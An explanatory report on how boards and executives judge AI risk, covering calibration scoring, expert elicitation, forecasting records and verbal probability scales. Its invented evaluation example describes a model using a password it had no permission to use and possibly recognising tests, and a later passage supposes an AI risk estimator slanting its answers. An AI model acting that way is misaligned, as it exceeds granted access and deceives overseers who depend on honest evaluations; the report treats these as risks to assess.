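# How Non-Technical Executives and Boards Form Calibrated Judgments About AI Risk

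## What a calibrated judgment is, and who briefs the leaders who must make it

Company executives and boards now make decisions that depend on how dangerous AI is, such as whether to give an AI agent access to the payments system, whether to release a new model, and how much to spend on defending against an attack that nobody has yet seen. Few of them can examine an AI system themselves, so they rely on intermediaries, which here means any person, body or AI tool that explains technical evidence to a leader who cannot assess it directly.

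A leader in that position can believe the right thing with too much or too little confidence, which matters because confidence determines how much money and delay they think a risk justifies. Psychologists and forecasters have good tools for measuring confidence but have hardly ever used them on directors judging AI risk. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related groups, such as intelligence analysts, officials and forecasters, and from surveys in which directors describe themselves.

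### Scoring a judgment

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. When a calibrated person calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Calibration can only be judged across many predictions. If a risk officer gives a breach a 70% chance and no breach comes, the estimate may still have been right. Overconfidence means being more certain than one's record of accuracy justifies, an error that researchers have measured in government officials.

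Suppose a director reads ten statements about the company's AI systems, such as "the vendor cannot see our customer data" and "the agent cannot pay an invoice without sign-off". The director gives each one a 90% chance of being true, and six turn out to be true. The usual measure of such estimates is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better.

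- Held at 90%: the six true statements cost (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 each and the four false ones cost 0.9² = 0.81 each. The total is 3.30, and the score is 0.33.
- Held at 60%: the true ones cost 0.16 each and the false ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.40, and the score is 0.24.

Saying 50% to every question, which expresses no view either way, scores 0.25, and the confident director did worse than that. The director who said 60% knew no more than the confident one about which statements were true, and did better only by claiming less certainty.

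Discrimination, the other half of the skill, means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. The director who said 60% all ten times shows none. Suppose a colleague gives 80% to five of the statements, of which four are true, and 40% to the other five, of which two are true. The colleague is just as well calibrated and scores 0.20. All three scores start from 0.24, the score anyone gets by stating the overall rate of true statements each time. Overconfidence adds a penalty of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 to the overconfident director's score, and discrimination takes 0.04 off the colleague's.

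A briefing can improve a board's judgment in two ways. It can make overconfident directors less sure of everything, which is quick but teaches them nothing about AI. It can also help them tell serious risks from minor ones, which requires evidence they can use.

### Alarm, false reassurance and deference

Suppose all the available evidence supports a 5% chance of a serious loss from an AI agent in the coming year. A director whose estimate rises from 2% to 5% during a briefing has learned something. If the estimate rises from 2% to 20% instead, the briefing has caused alarm, which is a rise in perceived risk or urgency larger than the evidence supports. If a director's estimate falls from 10% to 1%, the briefing has given false reassurance, which is a fall larger than the evidence supports.

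Under both definitions, calibration depends on whether the evidence justifies the change in an estimate, not on how high the final estimate is. If the evidence had supported 20%, then 20% would have been the calibrated answer, and a briefer who talked the board down to 5% would have misled it. This is easy to forget when a number frightens people. CIO Dive reported from a Conference Board survey that 60% of Fortune 500 chief executives ranked AI as the leading risk to their industry, up seven percentage points from the last quarter of 2025. To tell whether those executives were alarmed or were responding to evidence, we would need to know what they had seen in between.

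Deference is adopting an adviser's view without weighing the adviser's evidence, record or interests. It is harder to spot because it can produce a good estimate. A director who copies an adviser will score as well or as badly as the adviser does, and copying a good adviser feels the same as copying a bad one. A director can rely on an expert without deferring. Even a director who cannot follow a technical argument can ask how often the expert's earlier warnings came true and whether the expert gains if the board says yes.

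### From the test to the boardroom

This invented example follows a test finding from an evaluator to a board. The evaluator, who tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, runs a model through 500 simulated office tasks. In 15 of them (3%), the model uses a password it had no permission to use. The evaluator notes that the tests covered only office work and that the model may have recognised them as tests. The developer then publishes a risk report, its assessment of its models' dangers and the safeguards in place. The report includes the 3% figure and an overall rating of "low", with the evaluator's caveats in an appendix. A manager at a company that wants to buy the model writes "vendor rates risk low" in a paper that also requests the budget to deploy it. The company's risk committee sees a green square beside "AI" on a page of thirty squares. The committee's chair tells the full board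 that there were no concerns.

Nobody in this story lied. The developer moved the caveats out of sight, the manager dropped the 3%, and by the time the committee met, the square didn't show that the rating was the seller's own. The account also gained a colour and the manager's wish to deploy as it was passed along. The same chain can also exaggerate the risk. A security chief who wants a larger budget could open with the stolen password and leave out that it happened in 3% of the tasks.

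Large companies organize the upper levels of AI reporting in a fairly standard way. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for directors, describes one executive who leads on AI (a chief AI officer, or the head of strategy or operations), supported at some companies by a council of senior managers. On the board, the audit committee oversees AI risks within the company's general risk process, the compensation committee oversees the effects on staff, and the nominating committee oversees the directors' own training. Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee that could oversee all of these areas together. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), a survey of 772 directors and senior executives worldwide, found that 52% of boards deal with management on AI as a full board, 27% spread the work across every standing committee, and 13% use mainly one committee.

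The people who know most about a risk may never meet the directors. *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness* (Morrison, 2026) summarises a survey of 524 senior executives at public companies. One in ten attended every board meeting, another 17% attended most, and 42% attended some. Their most common suggestion for how management could make boards more effective, at 32%, was to be more open about key risks or internal challenges. Yet only 10% of these executives, who supply the board's information, thought that a lack of the right information was hampering its decisions.

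Protiviti's own publications contain a small example of a finding that was overstated when it was summarized. The survey asked respondents to pick the description that best fitted their perception of the return on their company's AI projects. Among those who perceived high returns, 63% said that AI was on the agenda of every board meeting, against 13% of those who perceived low returns. Protiviti's press release, *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), linked board discussion to "the financial value organizations are realizing" without saying that the returns were perceived. A director who read only the release would believe more than the survey could support, namely that frequent discussion goes with real financial returns and perhaps causes them.

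### Three different audiences

Most directors sit on the boards of companies that *use* AI. They ask about a product that somebody else made, and much of their evidence originates with the seller. They can usually refuse the product or switch vendors, and the losses they worry about fall mainly on their own company and its customers.

The few directors of companies that *build* AI are close to the evidence, because the company's own employees ran the tests. But a bad result can delay a release that the company's revenue depends on, and the worst harms would fall on people outside the company.

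Some executives also get warnings from government officials. An agency might tell the head of a bank, for instance, that attackers have a new AI tool. The official may have secret evidence that they can't show, so the executive can judge the warning only by the agency's record, its reasons for speaking now, and what it asks for.

A finding about one of these groups may not hold for another. The surveys below sample companies across industries, so they mostly describe the users.

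### Why AI risk is hard to judge

Data leaks, frauds and other ordinary failures happen often enough that a board can eventually tell which managers predict them badly. The gravest outcomes that people fear from AI, such as a mass-casualty attack carried out with its help or the loss of human control over it, have no track record. Without outcomes, nobody can calculate a Brier score or show that an expert who says 1% is better calibrated than one who says 10%. A board can test both experts on questions that resolve sooner and hope that their skill carries over to the graver ones.

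Even a long forecasting record would help less than it seems. If the true chance of some disaster is 1% and an adviser always says 3%, the adviser's expected Brier score is worse by (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004, a difference no one would notice. But a board using the adviser's figure to decide what to spend on prevention would estimate the expected loss at three times its true value. Errors of this size at low probabilities barely change the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, and many of the arguments about catastrophe concern such probabilities.

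AI systems also gain abilities within months, so a judgment that was sound in January can be out of date by June. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) points out that directors work part-time, meet periodically and rely heavily on information that others present to them. In Protiviti's survey, 26% of respondents said that AI came up at every board meeting, while at more than 40% of organisations the board discussed it rarely or only when management raised it. When a board waits for management to raise AI, management chooses when directors hear about it as well as what they hear. Boards seem to recognise the difficulty, since the *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) found that they expected keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their most significant challenge.

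Experts disagree so widely about the largest AI risks that a director who wanted to defer to them would first have to choose which experts to follow.

### Where directors stand

The largest recent survey of US boards is PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which the accounting and consulting firm published in September and which covered about 600 directors of public companies. When asked to name up to three skills their board needed to strengthen, 71% chose AI, more than twice the share for any other skill. When asked what mattered in the next recruit, 27% rated specialised expertise very important (the question gave cybersecurity, AI and sustainability as examples), while 81% gave that rating to fit with the board's culture and ways of working. More than half thought at least one colleague should leave the board. Of those, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up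 from 21% a year earlier, but only 36% said their board was taking skill gaps into account in its succession plans.

These directors worry mostly about AI risks that have a track record. Cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property led the list at 69%, followed by large investments without clear returns at 44% and people relying too heavily on AI outputs at 35%. A board could be well calibrated about all of these risks without having a considered view on catastrophic ones.

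Estimates of how much AI expertise boards already have depend almost entirely on who counts as an expert. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) put AI expertise among S&P 500 directors at 2.7% in 2025, based on company disclosures. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) used the classifications of Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, and found that about a fifth of non-executive directors had AI skills and 68% of companies had at least one such director. The datasets are six months apart, which is too little time to explain the gap. The second definition looks very loose, because 62% of the directors it credits with AI skills joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, so few of them can have run a company while it adopted the current technology. Only 23% of the 130 executives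 The Conference Board surveyed called their board highly fluent in AI, while 51% called it moderately fluent and 25% put its fluency at low or none.

New members are unlikely to close the gap soon. In the same survey, 21% of executives said their company planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. The Conference Board's *Fewer Fresh Faces are Entering Corporate Boardrooms* (2026) reports that first-time directors make up a shrinking share of appointments, as companies turn to experienced executives. Protiviti asked how boards and executives were building their knowledge of AI, and recruitment came last for both.

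| How they build AI knowledge | Boards | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Studying on their own | 55% | 55% |
| Briefings from management | 46% | 44% |
| Training sessions for the board | 37% | 31% |
| Following what rivals and the industry do | 34% | 47% |
| Speakers and advisers from outside | 34% | 39% |
| Talking to peers | 31% | 41% |
| Recruiting new directors for it | 7% | 10% |

The question concerned AI strategy, market opportunities and investments, so boards may use a different mix of sources for AI risk. If the mix is similar, management is the most common organised source, and only about a third of boards hear from an outsider who could contradict management.

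*Governing what's next* (2026), PwC's web summary of its survey, reports that 82% of directors see room to improve their board materials. That figure covers materials on every subject. By contrast, only 11% of executives in Morrison's summary thought that better materials would make the board more effective. On AI in particular, *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) reports, citing the PwC survey, that boards think poorly of the information behind their companies' AI strategy.

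All of these figures are self-reported, and consultancies, including PwC, collected several of them. Firms that sell advice to boards have some interest in finding that boards need it. The 71% is still fairly believable, since directors gain little by admitting a weakness. But it doesn't measure how well calibrated they are. None of these surveys collected probabilities from directors and then checked them, and a director who admits to knowing little about AI may well be better calibrated than a colleague who feels fluent. Protiviti's results have the same limit. Among companies that rated themselves advanced in AI, 56% named managing AI risk as a main obstacle, compared with 20% of beginners. That may be because people learn from experience what to fear, or because companies with more AI have more to lose.

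Some directors also use AI as an intermediary. According to PwC's guide, 40% of directors use AI in their oversight work, up from 35% a year earlier. The guide lists summarizing board papers as one way boards could use it.

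## How expert opinion on AI danger becomes a probability

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for AI-assisted attacks on power grids, so any probability for one has to come from people who know the subject. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine their probability judgments. Nuclear regulators have long relied on it, and researchers now apply it to AI. It can produce quite different probabilities depending on who answers, what the question covers and how the organisers combine the answers. None of the studies below questioned directors, so they cover the numbers a board receives but not how it uses them.

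### Delphi rounds

In an ordinary meeting, people drift towards the view of whoever is most senior or speaks first. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, prevents this by keeping the experts apart. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. The organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and each expert can revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the organisers report the final answers, whether or not the experts agree.

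For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. Each expert rated only those of the 24 AI risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated any one risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the same scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that nobody adds new AI safeguards, and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

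| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities (deception, weapons design, self-copying and others) | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. Even with them, none fell below 5%.

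A $100 billion loss is enough to count as "catastrophic", which is a much lower bar than the million deaths a director probably imagines on reading the word. Saeri and colleagues first set the loss threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They warn that experts may have pictured different ways of reaching the threshold. The 24 figures also overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count under two headings, so adding them up would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a convenient reference level with no objective standing, but they argue in the discussion section that such a probability would be intolerable under many risk frameworks.

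The panel's make-up probably raises the figures. Its members specialise in AI risk, and some nominated themselves. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to respond. Few panel members had any forecasting record, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first studies the evidence and makes a private estimate. The group then compares and debates the estimates, everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the second set mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. In the full version, each expert gives four numbers per question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess,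 and their confidence that the truth lies inside the range. Naming the extremes makes people less overconfident.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the protocol in a small pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They wanted to know what a score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles for AI models, implies about real crime. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group working without AI has a 25% chance of successfully building and deploying malware against a large company. Then they showed the experts five puzzles of rising difficulty. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

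The estimates were 30–35% for the models of late 2024 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

The wide range at the top comes mostly from a split between two groups, which the organisers had formed only to keep the discussions manageable. On the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts in one group finished at 55%, 60% and 60%, though one of them had started at 40% before the discussion. Both experts in the other group finished at 33%. The first group thought that low-skilled criminals would gain a great deal from a model this able. The second thought that real malware work is messier than a puzzle, so the score is weak evidence about it. The mean of the five estimates is 48%, which none of the experts gave.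 If the organisers had put everybody in one group, they might have published a narrower range and never learned that the experts disagreed about what the test measures.

Only five people answered at that stage, after the organisers had dropped two for misreading the question and others had left early. The pilot demonstrates the method, but five answers are far too few to estimate crime.

### Cooke's classical model

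In both studies every expert's opinion counts equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed weighting experts by how well they do on questions whose answers the organiser already knows and the experts don't. For each of these test questions, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These values cut the scale into four bins, and over many questions a calibrated expert's true answers should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The weighting rule is:

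weight = C × K if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

C = the probability that χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in each bin, pᵢ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this bad through luck. K measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad reference range, which gives more weight to informative experts. The organiser sets the cut-off α, usually at the level that gives the combined panel its best score on the test questions, and then rescales the weights to sum to one.

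Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. For the first, the true answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 in the four bins, which gives C = 0.62. For the second, they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half the true answers lie outside ranges that should have held 90% of them, and C is about 0.0001. Even if the second expert's K score is twice as high, that expert gets less than a thousandth of the total weight. Under this rule, narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, although in a meeting the person who gives a narrow range often sounds more knowledgeable.

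Weighting experts by their record requires test questions from the same field. An organiser could ask about past losses or attack counts for cybercrime, but has no comparable questions for loss of human control over AI. Neither the Delphi study nor the Cybench pilot weighted its experts this way.

### Three ways to pool the same answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 5% and 40%. The mean is 15.3% and the median is 5%. A third rule converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean and converts back. The odds are 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.667, the cube root of their product is 0.0708, and the pooled probability is 6.6%. Changing one expert's answer shows what drives each rule:

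| Three estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 1%, 5%, 80% | 28.7% | 5% | 11.4% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 40% | 15.0% | 5% | 3.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates and barely changes if the lowest one drops from 1% to 0.1%. It is still the right choice for a board that thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct and wants to calculate an expected loss. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are, which limits the influence of a crank but also of a lone expert who has noticed something the others missed. The geometric mean of odds gives a change from 1% to 0.1% about the same weight as a change from 50% to 9%, so it suits a board that believes its experts can tell such small probabilities apart. I know of no test that settles which rule works best for AI catastrophe, and there are no outcomes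 to test them against.

Saeri and colleagues published means, while the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the best-known standing panel on AI, publishes medians. For the three answers above, the mean is 15% and the median is 5%.

### Breaking an attack into steps

Asking an expert for the probability of a whole disaster forces them to do a long calculation in their head. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks that calculation into smaller estimates. It takes a few representative scenarios, such as a criminal gang extorting a hospital, and splits each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success. It estimates these values first for attackers without AI and then, using the IDEA protocol, for attackers whose AI model can solve benchmark tasks of rising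 difficulty. A computer then draws values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten gangs each make five attempts a year, for a total of 50. Getting in by email works 40% of the time, the malware works 25% of the time, and the final theft works 50% of the time, so 5% of attempts succeed. That means 2.5 successful attacks a year, and at $10 million each, an expected annual loss of $25 million. Replacing the 25% with the pilot's estimates for the fourth puzzle raises the loss to $33 million using the cautious group's 33%, or $58 million using the other group's average of 58%. Laying out the steps lets a director see which assumption is worth arguing about, which a single total would hide.

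One such model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field it threatens. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five security experts, each with a written background and temperament, and averaged their answers. In checks, the simulated experts' estimates rose as the benchmark tasks got harder and responded sensibly to changes in attackers and defences. Estimates based on two benchmarks of similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The estimates were also close to those of one of two groups of human experts, but this is weak evidence of accuracy where the humans disagree.

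AI systems are now generally good at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so adding more bots to the average doesn't help if their forecasts are poor. But the questions in a risk model are conditional: they are about how likely a crime would be if a particular AI model existed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI forecasters significantly worse at such "if" questions than at ordinary ones, and that the experts he consulted still ranked them below the top humans.

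Using an AI system to estimate the danger of AI systems also creates a problem of circularity, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) raises, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists. The system may share the blind spots of the systems it assesses, and a sufficiently capable one might slant its answers. A board that receives such an estimate should at least know that an AI system produced it.

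### How far apart the estimates are

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts repeated surveys to AI experts, to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey of May and June 2026. It asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

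| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

According to the Institute's summary, rapid progress makes such a catastrophe about five times more likely. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030, the date closest to a board's planning horizon, it is more than twelve times more likely.

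These numbers are far lower than the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities by 2030. Much of the gap comes from the definitions, since a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people and the Delphi threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion. LEAP's experts also answered a question with a lower bar, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031. So the Delphi panel gave a single category of risk a higher probability than LEAP's experts gave to any AI-driven event that met their lower bar, even though the Delphi threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher, but the Delphi definition also included intangible harms. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who answered and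 from the use of means instead of medians.

Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance of happening by 2050, higher than the experts did, while the public gave it 35%. A director who shares the public's instincts would find the estimates of both superforecasters and experts alarming, but would have little reason to dismiss them as fringe views on this question.

The standard reference before LEAP was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. Superforecasters said 9% and 1%. People still quote these figures, but they predate most of the AI systems that boards now deal with.

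Even a careful panel can mislabel its numbers. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its first report after a blogger, titotal, traced an error to the framing of one question. The question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, rather than how likely that progress was.

### How good the experts have been

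In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts against events. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's own forecasts also missed. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the LEAP panel's, but models reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the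 Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had that summer given this a 5% chance of happening within the year.

If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, the Brier penalty is 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. One such miss proves little, because about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. A run of misses in the same direction is harder to excuse, but these misses are less independent than they look. Almost all of them arose because AI improved faster than the old trend, and a forecaster who misjudged that would get many questions wrong at once.

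Forecasts have also been more accurate over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The clear failure was on Cybench, the hacking benchmark from the pilot, where forecasters underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

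A board that wants to follow the forecasters with the best record therefore has no clear choice. Superforecasters have the best record on world affairs but did worst on AI progress. AI experts did better on AI progress but tend to give higher probabilities to disasters, and nobody knows whether those higher probabilities are justified. Forecasters underestimated how capable AI would become, but this doesn't show that they also underestimate how often capability leads to harm. If they keep underestimating progress, a board should give the "rapid" row of the LEAP table more weight than the forecasters would.

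### Risks that nobody can score

Forecasts of the gravest AI risks can't be scored against a track record because there isn't one, and Jackson and colleagues point out that risk models are meant to help prevent the events that would create it. A sceptical director could fairly conclude that a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe is just an opinion expressed as a number.

One reply is to score the same experts on nearer events, and LEAP includes many such forecasts. Its median expert expects Americans to report cybercrime losses to the FBI of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panel also gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The results will soon show which panellists deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute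 has also begun to repeat old questions, as its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes, so readers can see who changes their mind as evidence arrives. But skill at forecasting cybercrime losses may not carry over to forecasting extinction. Skill at forecasting geopolitics carried over poorly to AI, even though those two subjects are much more alike.

The other reply is to test a risk model piece by piece. Researchers can't observe a catastrophe repeatedly, but they can measure whether novices with an AI model complete a step of an attack more often than novices without one. Murray and colleagues propose to publish their predictions for such experiments in advance. They also sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because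 it comes from a single reviewer.

The total can be wrong even if the estimate for each step is right. Most risk models multiply the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts think the attacker's AI is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 20% chance. The average chance per step is 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But a strong AI would complete all three steps 51.2% of the time and a weak one 0.8%, so the correct answer is their average, 26%, and assuming independence gives about half that. Modelling the correlations takes a lot of work, since ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated.

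Workshop participants also doubted that more detail helps when the data are poor. If most of a model's forty inputs are guesses, small changes to any of them can swing the result widely, even though the model looks more rigorous than one with four inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest varying the inputs to see which ones matter, and building several models on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the loss but all show that one safeguard reduces it more than another, a board can act on that ranking.

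Setting a limit on total risk is harder. Every model covers only some scenarios, so its total is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. A total above the board's limit is a good reason to stop a deployment, but if the total is below the limit, the board still doesn't know whether the omitted scenarios would push it over.

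## Stating probabilities in words or in numbers

Many organisations prefer to give decision-makers experts' estimates as verbal probabilities, which are words or phrases such as "likely" or "remote", rather than as numbers. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described the trouble this causes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the planner had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the wording but not on how likely the attack was. Members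 of a risk committee that signs off on "AI-related fraud is a serious possibility" may disagree in the same way, and asking each of them for a number would reveal it.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meanings of phrases about probability. They first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support, so they started again with five numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. They reserved "possible" for events to which nobody could assign odds, and banned adjectives in front of it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought that writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense of likelihood, and that many readers would miss a precise meaning anyway. Kent admitted that they were right about the readers, which he said he deplored.

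### Official scales

The agencies did eventually adopt a scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence, requires analysts to choose from one of two sets of terms when they state a likelihood:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
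| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

NATO uses its own five-band scale, in which "likely" covers 60–90% and "unlikely" covers 10–40%. An American analyst would call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while a NATO analyst would call it "likely". A company that receives warnings from both needs to know which scale each writer used.

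A board also needs to know whether the writer used a scale at all. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece by a former analyst, says that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited followed the US framework. Yet analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", which are both on the scale, so a reader can't tell from the page whether "likely" means 55–80% or just has its everyday meaning.

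The US scale is coarse at the low end, where many estimates of AI catastrophe lie. "Almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, though the expected loss at 5% is five times as large. The scale has no term for probabilities below 1%, and the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 in that range if progress is slow.

### What readers take the words to mean

Official scales help only if readers use them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019, *Verbal probabilities*) tested four ways of presenting the US scale with 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from real intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. For each one, they gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought the writers had in mind.

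| How the sentence gave the probability | Average overlap between the reader's range and the official band | Best guesses inside the official band |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the full scale | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with numbers in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures understate readers' accuracy. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–70% scored only 40%, even though that range lies inside the official 55–80%. Readers' best guesses are a fairer measure, and with words alone, about four in ten of them fell outside the official range. Fewer than half of the people who had a link to the scale opened it, and those who did looked it up for only two of the eight sentences on average. Board members would probably make no more use of a key to the terms on the last page of a board paper.

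*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested numbers without words, which Wintle and colleagues had not done, with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. Everyone first saw the NATO terms, in most cases with their percentages, and then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 civilians displaced in a crisis. Depending on the version, the analyst said it was "likely" that half of them would survive, gave a 60–90% chance, or gave both the word and the range. Other participants read the equivalent forecasts for "unlikely", or read about deaths instead of survival.

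Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those who read only the word gave a best guess inside the intended range. The figure was 69% whether people read the number alone or with the word, so adding the word did not help. The median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely".

Many people who read only words seem not to have turned them into a probability. Of them, 23% answered exactly 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw both formats and 3% of those who saw only numbers. The forecast may have contributed, because it was about half of the civilians, and "half" was the only fraction in the words-only version. That might also explain why words did worse here than in the Australian-led experiment, even though NATO's bands are wider and so easier to hit. But when Mandel and Irwin removed everyone who had answered about 50%, numbers still produced better agreement.

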